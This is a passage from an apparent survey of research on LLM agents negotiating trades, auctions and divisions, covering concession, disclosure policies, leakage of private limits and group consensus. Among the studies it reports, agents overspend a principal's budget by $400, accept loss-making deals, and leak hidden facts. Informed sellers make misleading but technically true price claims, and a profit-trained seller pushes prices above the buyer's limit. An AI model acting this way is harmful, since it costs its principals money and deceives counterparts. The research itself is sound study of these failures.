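The most successful model opened with extreme offers, held out for a long time and then conceded enough to close. It got both the largest share of the surplus and the highest rate of deals. Bergemann and colleagues explain this as price discrimination, which means getting different prices from customers with different limits. For example, a seller who needs 50 may not know whether the buyer's limit is 60 or 90. If the seller asks 95 and comes down in steps, a buyer with a limit of 90 may settle at 80, while a buyer with a limit of 60 waits until the price reaches 58. Opening at 58 would get the seller only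 58 from either buyer. The method fails if the buyer with the limit of 90 is also prepared to wait, so patience is valuable on both sides. Opening offers also act as anchors, shifting the other side's idea of a reasonable price.

As buyers, cautious models that conceded quickly captured the smallest share of the surplus, as one would expect. Surprisingly, they also completed the fewest deals, possibly because a buyer who jumps from 50 to 75 leads the seller to expect another jump, but can then raise its offer by only 5 more.

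This is compatible with the MIT finding that warm agents close more deals, because warmth in the competition referred to an agent's manner, while the Yale measure counts how far and how fast an agent moves its price. An agent can be friendly and hold its price, as Therapist 2.0 did. Together, the studies suggest that kind words prevent impasses while giving up less on price than early concessions do, although neither study varied the two separately in a controlled way.

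The claim that hard bargaining loses no deals is less well supported. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, LLMs and programs that reason by Bayesian probability. The Bayesian programs earned the most, but the other side often rejected their aggressive proposals. The LLMs tended to propose cautious trades, which others usually accepted. Whether hard bargaining loses deals may depend on what follows the opening offer, since an extreme offer loses the deal if the agent sticks to it or the protocol leaves no time to moderate it.

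Some models also choose their anchors poorly. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four LLMs with human negotiators and found that the models anchored at the extremes of the range of possible deals regardless of how strong their position was, while people adapted. It also found no improvement in better models, but that finding looks dated. Bergemann and colleagues found large differences between leading models, and *PieArena language agents negotiating against Yale MBAs* has since described agents that outperform trained business students. Benchmarks from 2023 and 2024, in which models varied little in strategy and often accepted inferior offers, are now mainly of historical interest.

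Bergemann and colleagues report that even leading models still accepted deals at a loss and failed to walk away when no worthwhile deal existed. *The art of the automated negotiation*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone priced at about $1,000. The agent bought it for $900, which was about $100 below the asking price but $400 over the buyer's budget.

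A weaker agent can also lose money without breaking any limit. In the retail negotiations that Stanford HAI reports, buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than they would have if the agents had been equally capable. Bergemann and colleagues found that the gap depends on how far apart the buyer's and seller's limits are. Strong models kept a similar share of the surplus on cheap and expensive items, while weak models did well only on expensive items, where the limits were so far apart that even a poorly chosen offer was likely to fall between them.

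Training can change how readily a model concedes. Bergemann and colleagues at Yale first trained two smaller open models, Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to imitate transcripts of synthetic negotiations. This roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but reduced the number of deals. The team then used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The number of deals recovered, but part of the gain in surplus disappeared. The team attributes this to the scoring, which did not distinguish a sensible decision to walk away from a foolish acceptance, so a model trained this way learns to close a deal at any price.

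### LLMs against other negotiating programs

A tournament between LLMs and conventional software shows premature concession clearly. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) simulates a freight market in which shippers and carriers bargain over transport prices. Every shipper negotiates with every carrier at the same time, for at most twelve turns. They exchange only prices, acceptances and refusals. A matching procedure then pairs each shipper with at most one carrier, so a carrier can agree on a price and still lose the job to a cheaper rival.

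The main tournament compared nine conventional programs. A separate set of markets tested nine LLMs for 40 simulated days in each role. The LLMs came from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 families and had 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each LLM competed with three of the programs. The simplest followed a fixed schedule of concessions. The second, an optimiser, fitted a line to the other side's past offers to predict the next one, then searched for the price with the best expected result. The third had learned to imitate the optimiser.

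The table below gives selected results. A carrier's margin is its price minus the normal price for the route, and it can be negative because the rules let carriers charge somewhat less than the normal price. A participant without a match scores zero.

| Negotiator | Carrier's match rate | Carrier's mean margin | Shipper's match rate | Shipper's mean profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation-learned program | 100% | $68.6 | 99% | $1,117.7 |
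| Optimiser | 100% | $63.9 | 100% | $1,148.8 |
| Fixed schedule | 100% | −$60.9 | 100% | $1,163.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | $25.4 | 97% | $1,264.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% | −$20.9 | 100% | $908.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | −$113.0 | 100% | $548.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | −$18.1 | 50% | $2.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 2.5% | −$0.4 | 2.5% | $3.8 |

The LLMs lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the optimiser and its imitator by a statistically significant margin and won none. A high match rate means little by itself. Llama 3.1 8B found a partner every time, but as a carrier it did so by selling at an average of $113 below the normal price.

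Counting unmatched days as zero also makes agents that fail to find a match look better. Llama 3.2 1B scored better as a carrier than its larger relative only because it went without a match on most days and so had fewer chances to lose money. Two of the LLMs' four significant wins over the fixed schedule have the same cause. DeepSeek-R1 70B hardly negotiated because it needed about 92 seconds for each answer on the researchers' single graphics card, and the time limit was 90 seconds.

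The exception is Llama 3.3 70B, which as a shipper earned the highest average profit of all twelve participants, although its lead was not statistically significant. None of the LLMs in the tournament is newer than early 2025, so the results do not show that today's best models would lose to an optimiser. The results also come from a game without conversation, where warmth and persuasion have no role and success depends almost entirely on calculating the next price accurately.

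The main tournament raises a problem for all experiments with isolated pairs, because an agent that does well in them may rarely win business once it has rivals. One program was trained by reinforcement learning in single negotiations without rivals. As a carrier, it found a match 62% of the time in a balanced market but only 16% of the time when shippers were scarce, because it held out for prices that rivals undercut. The fixed schedule matched 93% of the time in the balanced market but lost an average of $45.8 per negotiation, so a high match rate may come from selling below the normal price.

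### Rules for messages

Albayaydh and Zhao's experiments compare free dialogue with strict rules about messages on the same task. Such rules seem like an obvious remedy if agents lose track of offers or accept deals they should refuse.

Albayaydh and Zhao had two agents negotiate how to divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. In the basic case, the first agent values a unit of A at 2 and a unit of B at 1, and the second agent's values are the reverse. They tested three conditions, running 30 trials of each condition with two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout.

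In the first condition, the agents talked until they agreed on a division or ran out of messages. In the second, they had to use a protocol with fixed types of message. An offer had to state the turn, the deadline and the proposed share of each good, and an acceptance had to refer to a specific offer. Further rules kept the deadline fixed and the turns in order, and prevented the two agents' shares from adding up to more than the whole.

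The third condition added the researchers' checking layer, a program between the two agents. If a message broke a rule, the program returned it to the sender with an explanation of the error, and the sender could correct it. If a message was legal but looked like a mistake, the program delivered it with a warning. The program also logged every message and check.

| Model | Condition | Agreements in 30 trials | Mean efficiency of agreements | Standard deviation |
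|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free dialogue | 27 (about 29 after audit) | 75.3% | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Protocol | 30 | 75.8% | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Protocol and checks | 30 | 78.2% | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free dialogue | 28 | 76.1% | 9.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Protocol | 30 | 83.5% | 6.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Protocol and checks | 30 | 82.8% | 5.8 |

The first figure needs the audit because the program that searched the free dialogue for agreements missed some. In an earlier run, faults in the program had put Llama 3.1's success rate at only 70%. After correcting them, the researchers measured 90% and read the three remaining failures themselves. In one, the agents had plainly agreed, but neither wrote the required word "ACCEPT". In another, the word appeared on the wrong line. Only the third involved real confusion, with an agent accepting its own counter-proposal. Counting the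 first two as agreements gives 29 out of 30, or about 97%.

The remaining gap, 29 or 28 agreements against 30, is too small to show that rules make agreement more likely. If Llama 4 Scout's two failures fell at random among the 60 trials in the free and protocol conditions, both would land in the same condition about half the time. Thirty successes in 30 trials are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. The experiment does show that these two models can usually reach an agreement by talking, which is strong evidence against the idea that free dialogue routinely breaks down even in a simple case.

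This experiment is weaker evidence that free dialogue is safe. Both agents wanted a deal and almost any division was better than none, so neither had a limit it could break. Neither tried to deceive the other or inject instructions. Agents that score 100% on this task can still overspend when buying something, for example by going $400 over budget on a phone.

A protocol does not necessarily prevent that either. Bergemann and colleagues' agents made their binding offers through a structured tool and still accepted deals at a loss. A checking layer between the two sides can confirm that an acceptance of 90 is well formed, but it can't detect that the price is too high unless it has the buyer's limit of 80. The freight simulation had each agent's permitted range and treated any price outside it as an illegal move, which guaranteed that no agent closed a deal beyond its limit. In a real sale,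 such a check fits most naturally on the principal's own side, where the limit can stay private.

Rules can also cause failures. In one freight negotiation, DeepSeek-R1 7B tried to accept a deal but included the price, $3,022.19, in a field that had to be empty for an acceptance. It made the same error three times in a row and forfeited. Albayaydh and Zhao's protocol requires an agent to give a reason if it makes an offer worse for itself two turns in a row. This might trip up a sensible bargainer, since ordinary haggling often involves such concessions, as when a seller comes down from 75 to 69 and then to 67.

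The best argument for a protocol is that other software has to act on the result. A person reading the dialogue could see that the two agents had agreed, but a payment system using the same search program would have recorded an impasse. Bergemann and colleagues let the agents converse freely but have them make offers through a separate formal channel, so that software can read the agreement.

### Missed trades across issues

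The more serious loss in Albayaydh and Zhao's task is in efficiency. The best division gives all of A to the first agent and all of B to the second, for a total value of 200 + 200 = 400. An even split of each good gives each agent 50 × 2 + 50 × 1 = 150, for a total of 300, or 75% of the maximum. In free dialogue, both models averaged barely more than the even split would give.

Economists call the better solution logrolling, in which each side gives way on the issue it cares about less. Suppose the two agents start from the even split, and the first gives up 10 units of B in return for 10 units of A. It loses 10 in value and gains 20, and so does the second agent. They could repeat this until they had nothing left to trade. An even split looks fair and ends the discussion quickly, so agents that tend to be agreeable are likely to stop there. They then report a successful negotiation, though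 they have missed a quarter of the possible value.

Here the protocol did help Llama 4 Scout, whose efficiency rose from 76.1% to 83.5%, a large gain compared with the variation between trials. Having to state a separate share for each good may have prompted the model to consider unequal shares, though the experiment did not isolate the cause. Llama 3.1 hardly improved, but adding the checks reduced the standard deviation of its results from 15.2 to 8.3 percentage points. Albayaydh and Zhao call the reduction in variation their most robust finding because it appeared in both models. But Llama 4 Scout's standard deviation fell only from 6.6 to 5.8 points, which could easily be chance.

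Results from the MIT competition suggest that preparation addresses the problem more directly than message rules do. An agent that has ranked the issues in advance can tell which ones to concede, and this kind of preparation put one agent in the 99th percentile for value created. A prepared agent still has to find out which issues matter to the other side.

### Truthful bids and a three-way division

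Albayaydh and Zhao's auction tested whether agents follow the incentives a protocol gives them. Three agents bid for one item, for example with values of 40, 65 and 90. In this version of the Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The agent that valued the item most won it in all 30 trials with both models. Llama 4 Scout always bid truthfully, so its winning bids were exactly 90. Llama 3.1 rarely bid truthfully, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100.

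The difference did no harm in this auction, because every bid in that range beats 65. It would matter if the rival's bid were closer to the item's value. An agent that values the item at 90 and bids 75 loses to a rival who bids 80, and misses a gain of 10. If it bids 100 against a rival's 95, it wins but pays 95, which is 5 more than the item is worth to it. An overseer who checked only whether the right agent won would see no difference between the two models until such a case arose.

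Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a mechanism's guarantee does not automatically hold for the agents that use it, so replacing an agent's model could change its bidding even if the protocol stays the same. Two models are enough to show that such differences exist, but too few to show which models bid truthfully. Llama 4 Scout's thirty identical bids also provide little more evidence than a single bid would.

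In a third task, three agents had to divide five jobs, each knowing only its own costs, and all three had to state exactly the same assignment within six rounds. They agreed in only 1 of 24 trials, on an assignment with 52.2% efficiency. The researchers ran out of their daily allowance of model calls before they could finish. They also found that a programming error had imposed the strict protocol on the agents in the free-dialogue condition.

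The failure shows that a strict message format is not enough to produce agreement, but not whether rules are better than conversation. The cause could be the third agent, the demand for an exact match, the small model or the short time limit. The researchers had not saved the transcripts, which might have revealed which it was.

### Agreements that fail when carried out

Even a clear agreement on good terms may later fail. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates six countries negotiating in pairs over tariffs and shares of trade. Software translates each signed agreement into specific terms, checks whether they are possible and simulates the resulting trade. The score combines growth, inflation, unemployment, the trade balance and whether countries obtained the goods they needed.

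An agreement can fail in two ways. The agents may agree on "market access" without naming a product or a share that the software can apply, so nothing changes. Or the terms may be valid, but the exporter can't meet them. If two importers each sign for 60 units and the exporter can produce only 100, each receives 50 under equal priority. The second importer's deal therefore reduces what the first receives, even though neither took part in the other's negotiation.

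GPT-4o-mini agents told to reason step by step reached agreement on 75% of proposals, but scored only 57.1 on the index. Kong and colleagues' own agent, TACTIC, used the same model and kept a record of what earlier agreements had delivered. It agreed on 85% and scored 68.8. A simple rule-based agent agreed on 35% and scored 46.9.

The agreement rate ranks the five types of agent that Kong and colleagues tested in the same order as the index does, but the sizes of the differences don't match. Between the rule-based agent and the step-by-step one, agreement rises by 40 percentage points and the index by 10.2. From the step-by-step agent to TACTIC, agreement rises by only 10 points, but the index rises by 11.7. These figures support a milder conclusion than Kong and colleagues' claim that the agreement rate is a poor proxy for value.

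The most informative comparison is between two versions of TACTIC. Both could plan, remember and model their opponents within a single run of the simulation, but only one carried lessons from past deliveries into the next run. They started almost level, at 58.4 and 58.2. By the end of 20 runs, the version that carried lessons over had reached 73.2, while the other had reached 65.2. Both used the same model and had the same conversational skill, so the advantage came from learning which partners and products had delivered what was agreed. It may be smaller in other tests, because the researchers designed the agent and the test together.

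## Experiments that change what agents know about each other

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that hidden limits can make even ideal bargainers miss a possible deal. Letting agents see more of each other could prevent this, but it also shows an agent how much it can demand. In the 80/50 sale, a seller's agent that learns the buyer's limit is 80 knows that a deal is possible, and also that it could ask for 79.

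In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) measured both effects. They varied the information policy (what each agent learns about the others and in how much detail) and kept the markets, instructions and rules fixed. They tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. In the main experiments, all agents in a market ran on the same model and had instructions to maximise their own gains.

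### Three markets and three levels of detail

In the trade market, two agents swap units of two resources. They can see each other's stock but not how much the other values a unit. In the bargaining market, a buyer and a seller take turns making offers for one item. In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each name a single price at the same time. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest ask, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Each pair whose bid is at least as high as its ask trades at the midpoint of the two prices.

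At the lowest level of disclosure, agents know only their own values. With coarse disclosure, they also learn something about each other's values, but not the exact figures. Traders learn which resource the other prefers, bargainers learn that some price would suit both, and auction participants learn how the buyers rank by value and the sellers by cost. With full disclosure, agents know everyone's exact values.

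Erdogan and colleagues measure the result as realised performance,

*W* = (*S*(outcome) − *S*(no trade)) / (*S*(best outcome) − *S*(no trade)),

where *S* is the total gain in trade and auctions. *W* is 1 if the agents obtain everything available and 0 if nobody trades. In bargaining, where the price does not change the total, *S* is Nash's product of the two sides' gains. In the 80/50 sale, *W* is 1 at a price of 65, 0.56 at 75 and 0.13 at 79.

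Candidate quality, *Q*, is the value, on the same scale, of the best offer either agent made that would have left neither worse off. The gap *L* = *Q* − *W* is the value that the agents found but did not obtain. In the auction, nobody proposes pairings, so *Q* is the total gain if every profitable pair formed by the ranking had traded.

### Extractive counteroffers

Suppose agent A has two units of X and one of Y, while agent B has one of X and two of Y. A values each unit of X at 45 and each unit of Y at 55. B values each unit of X at 95 and each unit of Y at 5. These values come from the study's markets.

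| Trade | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gives one X for one Y | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| A gives two X for two Y | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| A gives one X for two Y | 65 | 85 | 150 |

If B offers two Y for two X, A can counter by offering only one X for the two Y. This would raise A's gain from 20 to 65, but lower B's from 180 to 85 and the total from 200 to 150. Erdogan and colleagues call a counteroffer extractive when it raises the proposer's gain but lowers both the other side's gain and the total. If B accepts, *Q* is 1, *W* is 0.75 and *L* is 0.25.

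Coarse disclosure is enough to find the best trade here. A prefers Y and B prefers X, so they should swap all they can. But A can't tell from the ranking whether B would accept its counteroffer of one X for two Y. If B valued X at 55 and Y at 45, that trade would leave B 35 worse off, and B would refuse. With the exact values, A can see that B would still gain 85. In this market, the extra detail only helps A claim more of the gains.

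Across the experiments, full disclosure moved results in both directions.

| Market | Model | *W*, coarse disclosure | *W*, full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Trade | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Bargaining, six messages | GPT-6 Sol | 71% | 83% |
| Bargaining, six messages | GPT-5.1 | 77% | 57% |
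| Bargaining, six messages | Grok 4.7 | 71% | 17% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

In trade, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 already obtained over 97% of the possible gains when they had only rankings, so exact values could barely improve their trades. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna had much more room to improve. In markets that gave B more room to extract, GPT-6 Sol's extractive counteroffers rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. B's gain grew by 11.1% of the maximum total, and A's shrank by 22.5%.

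GPT-6 Luna also made more extractive counteroffers under full disclosure, yet its total gains rose, so the number of these counteroffers does not predict the result by itself. The instructions probably encouraged them as well. Agents with exact values had to calculate the other side's gain from each serious offer and use it only to predict whether the other side would accept. An agent instructed to keep a supplier's goodwill might use the same figures differently.

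Knowing exact values also helps more when good trades are harder to find. With ten resources, agents have to choose which ones to exchange, because some transfers reduce the total. In this setting, full disclosure improved the best proposal for all ten models and the final result for nine. GPT-5.1, which did worse with full disclosure when there were two resources, rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the possible gains when there were ten.

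### Bids and asks that stop crossing

An example with one buyer and one seller shows how the auction losses can arise. The buyer values the item at 80, and the seller's cost is 50. If neither knows the other's figure, the buyer might bid 70 and the seller might ask 60, and they would trade at 65. If each knows the other's figure, the buyer may bid 52, knowing the seller would still gain, and the seller may ask 78, knowing the buyer would still gain. The bid is then below the ask, so they do not trade, even though both would have gained at either price.

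Under full disclosure, sellers in every model asked for prices further above their costs, and buyers in every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash bid further below their values. Total gains fell for the same nine of the ten models. They fell most where even the least valuable worthwhile trade offered a large gain. Where that gain was small, full disclosure helped several models complete more trades. *Q* stayed above 0.99 throughout, so the loss came from the prices rather than the pairings, though the auction did the pairing for the agents.

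Having only one round probably matters a great deal. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, used a similar game in which one buyer and one seller named prices simultaneously for up to six rounds. When each knew the other's limit, all five models reached a deal in at least 98.8% of their negotiations. But they needed about three to five rounds on average, so many of those negotiations would have failed with only one round.

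In Erdogan and colleagues' bargaining market, disclosure harmed the division of the surplus more than the rate of agreement. In a six-message negotiation, the agent that moves first also makes the last offer, in the fifth message, and the other can only accept or reject it. When both agents' limits are known, the first mover can therefore take nearly the whole surplus. Grok 4.7 agents came close to this, with sellers taking 98.7% of the surplus when they moved first and 17.4% when the buyer did. Full disclosure raised Grok's agreement rate from 80% to 100% but lowered *W* to 0.17, which corresponds to a price of about 51 or 79 in the 80/50 sale.

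GPT-5.1 also became more inclined to hold out under full disclosure. 17 of its 30 six-message negotiations continued to a final offer, compared with 5 under coarse disclosure. In 13 of those 17, the agent making the offer asked for more than it had asked for before. This behaviour might suit a principal whose agent moves first. Most of the other models shared more evenly under full disclosure, and *W* improved for seven of the ten models.

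### When only one side knows

In Erdogan and colleagues' auctions, an agent that alone knew both limits benefited, as one would expect. With all four models tested, sellers took a larger share when only sellers had exact values and a smaller share when only buyers did. In bargaining, the benefit depended on who could make an offer. When negotiations consisted of one offer and one reply, informed sellers who made the offer gained more than under coarse disclosure in all ten models, but those who could only reply gained nothing extra in nine of the ten.

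In the six-round game run by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, by contrast, the uninformed side took more of the surplus with all five models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, buyers took about 70% when only the seller knew both limits, and sellers took 68% when only the buyer knew them.

The opening offers help explain this. The uninformed agents knew only a range containing the other side's limit, and in about two thirds of trials they opened beyond the actual limit. For example, a buyer that knows only that the seller needs between 35 and 65 may open at 38, although the seller needs 50. An informed buyer knows the seller won't accept 38 and opens higher. The uninformed buyer concedes more later but still gets the better deal. Informed agents also conceded more than they did when both sides knew everything, perhaps because they could see that a deal was available and settled for it.

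The informed agents did try to use their advantage in conversation. One seller with a limit of $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price. A judge model rated the informed agents between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. Their misleading claims did not win them better prices. Being uninformed was also fairly safe in this experiment, because a profitable deal always existed and agents had several rounds to retreat from an opening offer the other side could not accept.

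In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale and gave some of them a ranked list of the other side's priorities. When only the seller had the list, the buyer's average score rose by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1, the seller's fell by 0.044, and failed negotiations rose from 13% to 22%. The seller's written reasoning showed that it understood what the buyer wanted, but it tended to grant those wishes without asking for enough in return. Requiring both agents to name a concession and a matching demand before each offer did not make the agreements more efficient.

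Cosentino and colleagues used open models from 2025. Erdogan and colleagues used mostly newer models, several of which clearly used what they knew to make harder demands. The tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but full disclosure may become riskier as models get better at using what they learn. Training can have the same effect. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit, one version of the seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, and its honesty rating fell.

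### Pairs of different models

Real agents will often meet agents that run on other models, so Erdogan and colleagues tested all six pairings of four models (Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5) and had the models swap roles.

In trade, the results of pairs of identical agents sometimes predict those of a mixed pair. When each model traded with a copy of itself, full disclosure lowered GPT-5.1's result by 8.8 percentage points and raised Claude Sonnet 5's by 13.5, an average gain of 2.35. When the two models traded with each other, full disclosure raised their result by an average of 2.4 points across the three types of market.

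The same calculation fails in the auction. Gemini 3.7 Flash benefited from full disclosure when it filled every role, and Claude Sonnet 5 lost only 1.6 points. Averaging their results predicts a loss of less than one point, but every mixed pair lost between 4.9 and 14.6 points. Bids and asks fail to match if even one side pushes its prices too far, so a model gets little protection from keeping its own prices moderate.

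*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports on 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts in which only the buyer knew what demand to expect. When Google's models negotiated with each other, they split the surplus about evenly. Against other companies' best models, Google's best model got 48% of the surplus as a seller but 67% as a buyer. A designer who had tested only identical agents would have missed its advantage as a buyer.

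An information policy therefore needs testing with the mix of models that will use it, in both roles. Even then, the results may not hold in an open marketplace, where a participant can change its model without telling anyone.

### Limits that leak anyway

Even if a designer tells only one agent about a limit, that agent may reveal it to the other side. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 negotiations in which agents held private facts that affected the task, such as a hidden deadline. GPT-5 leaked 25.0% of these facts when explicitly told what to keep private and 35.1% when not told. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked 50.7% and 56.0%, respectively. Most of the leaks were hints, not outright statements, and GPT-5 itself judged what counted as a leak. The models are now old, but the experiment shows why telling an agent to keep a fact private is a weak safeguard.

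An agent that never mentions its limit can still reveal it through its offers. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, gives the example of a buyer with a budget of $3,000 who offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The second increase, $100, is 40% of the first, $250. If each further increase is also 40% of the one before, the offers will level off at about $3,017, so the seller can estimate the budget.

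Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations and trained three kinds of program to predict the buyer's limit from the offers. Their estimates were within 5% of the range about 82–83% of the time. Adding random variation to the offers, mostly in the early rounds, reduced this to between 33% and 40%. It also lowered the rate of successful negotiations from 97.0% to 90.4% and made negotiations take about 43% longer. The simulated buyers followed a formula that always ended at their limit, which made the limit unusually easy to predict. Rani trained the programs only on offers without the random variation, so an attacker that adapted to the variation might do better.

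### Mediators that hold private information

A mediator could use exact values to find a good trade without showing them to the negotiators. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with four models on 30 trade markets. A third copy of the model proposed one trade to maximise the total gain, and both agents had to accept it. With full information, the mediator achieved nearly the maximum gain. With only rankings or less, it did worse than agents that talked directly, because it had to make its proposal without asking the agents any questions.

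This is the opposite of the result for direct negotiation on the same markets, where coarse disclosure was better. The comparison does not isolate the effect of who held the information, because the mediator also had a different goal and procedure. The researchers also supplied the true limits themselves, so the comparison leaves out any incentive agents would have to misreport them to a coordinator.

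The incentive to hide information is weaker once the parties have agreed on a price. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) tested a post-deal procedure with people negotiating the sale of a web domain. After each pair reached a deal, an LLM interviewed both sides separately and proposed a revised agreement, which took effect only if both accepted. A buyer with an urgent product launch would hide it while negotiating the price, because the seller could charge more. Once the price is agreed, the buyer can mention the launch and get a faster transfer.

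Both sides accepted the revision in 65 of 75 pairs. The price stayed the same in 73 pairs, and the changes mostly added terms such as payment dates or help with the transfer. Participants rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in a group without a mediator. Part of that difference may come from the attention participants received by being interviewed, which the other group was not, and the study did not measure whether the new terms were worth anything in practice. Still, the results suggest that it is useful for the parties to settle the price before they disclose their other interests.

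An inventor has to explain an idea to sell it, but a buyer who has heard the explanation may no longer need to pay. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents for both sides negotiate inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can prove which program it is running. If they reach no deal, the program deletes everything they said, so the inventor's agent can safely disclose the whole idea.

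The agent still has to recognise that its environment is secure. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) asked ten models to describe inventions to a buyer and scored each reply from 0 for no disclosure to 1 for full disclosure. The average rose from 0.30 to 0.45 when the prompt simply stated that the environment was secure. A successful technical check raised it only to 0.47, while a failed check lowered it to 0.09. Models differed widely in their response to a successful check, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosing far more and GPT-4o far less. Agents that disclose more because of an unverified claim are also easy to deceive, since a dishonest buyer can make the same claim.

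Cryptography can reduce how much agents must trust the mediator. An agent can split its limit of 80 into two numbers that look random, say 23 and 57, and send one to each of two servers, which calculate jointly without seeing the limit. This fails if the servers share their numbers, and an agent can still submit a false limit.

### How much to disclose

The case for full disclosure is strongest when a deal is hard to find. In Erdogan and colleagues' bargaining markets with a surplus of 15 or less, it improved the score of all six mixed pairs, by 7.7 to 77.7 points. One conversation between two Claude Sonnet 5 agents illustrates why. The seller's cost was 35 and the buyer's value was 41.4, but the agents knew only that some price would work. The seller asked for 70 and then 55, and the buyer accepted 55 even though it had noted in its reasoning that it would take a loss. A safeguard blocked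 the sale. If the agents had known both figures, they could have gone straight to a price around 38. But in markets with a large surplus, full disclosure lowered the score of every pair that included GPT-5.1, by 13.3 to 28.4 points.

Secrecy can also inconvenience others. In *CalBench*, Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents schedule meetings without seeing one another's calendars. An agent that does not reveal how inconvenient it would be to move an appointment protects its principal's privacy, but the others cannot share the inconvenience fairly. When some appointments were more inconvenient to move than others, GPT-5.4 Mini revealed much less than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and caused more than three times as much avoidable inconvenience. Llama 4 Maverick revealed even less but caused the least of all, so withholding information does not have to increase avoidable inconvenience.

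However, hidden information prevents fewer agreements than one might expect. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the agents agreed 98.9% of the time even though the seller did not know the expected demand. They took an average of 2.98 rounds, while ideal bargainers would have taken 1.25. Under the study's assumptions about how waiting reduces value, the delay used up 21–34% of the possible surplus. Software agents can exchange several messages in seconds, so the true loss may be much smaller unless the goods are perishable or a rival is waiting.

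Agents can also use those extra messages to learn each other's values. When Erdogan and colleagues extended trade negotiations from two messages to twelve, GPT-5.1 gained 30.6 percentage points if it initially knew only its own values, but 2.8 if it knew everyone's. Eight of the ten models showed the same pattern, though the experiment covered only six markets.

For simple trades and sales with plenty of surplus, the evidence favours giving agents coarse facts first and leaving them room to talk. Knowing that a deal exists, or how the other side ranks its priorities, often helps agents find a deal without revealing how much the other side would concede. Sharing exact values is worth the risk when there are many options or the margin is thin, though it may be better to give them to a mediator both sides trust than to the opposing agent. Coarse disclosure can also reduce gains, as withholding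 figures from Claude Sonnet 5 in a simple trade loses 13.5 points of the possible gains.

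## Experiments in which a group must settle on one choice

The two driving models that pulled over to opposite sides of the road had no chance to talk first. Agents that can talk still sometimes fail to agree, even when they all want to agree and don't mind which option they choose.

### Agreeing on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent in a group a random whole number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to settle on one number. No agent gained anything from a particular result, so none had a reason to bargain. In each round, every agent proposed a number with a short public explanation, read all the other proposals, and voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

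A result counted as valid if all the honest agents ended with the same number and one of them had started with it. If the group voted to stop without meeting this condition, the result was invalid. If the group ran out of rounds, the result counted as no consensus.

The agents ran on two small Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They reached valid consensus in only 41.6% of runs, although none of them was trying to prevent it. The rate was 67.4% with the larger model and 15.8% with the smaller one. Across both models, it fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen.

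The prompt also affected consensus. The larger model reached valid consensus in 75.4% of runs when the prompt assured the agents that everyone in the group was honest and cooperative, and in 59.1% when it warned of possible Byzantine agents. The warning also roughly doubled the time to converge. Part of the gap in consensus rates may come from the assurance rather than the warning.

### Why the groups stalled

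Most of the groups that failed ran out of rounds. Suppose four agents start with 12, 20, 31 and 41. All of them are willing to change their number, but their instructions don't specify which number to choose. Two agents might switch to 12, the lowest number, while the other two switch to 31, the number nearest the average. If both pairs give way in the next round, they swap numbers and the group is still split.

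The agents read all the proposals before they vote. An agent that sees two different numbers has a good reason to vote to continue, so disagreement uses up rounds instead of producing an invalid result. An invalid result would require two thirds of the group to overlook a visible split or to settle on a number that nobody started with, such as the average of 26.

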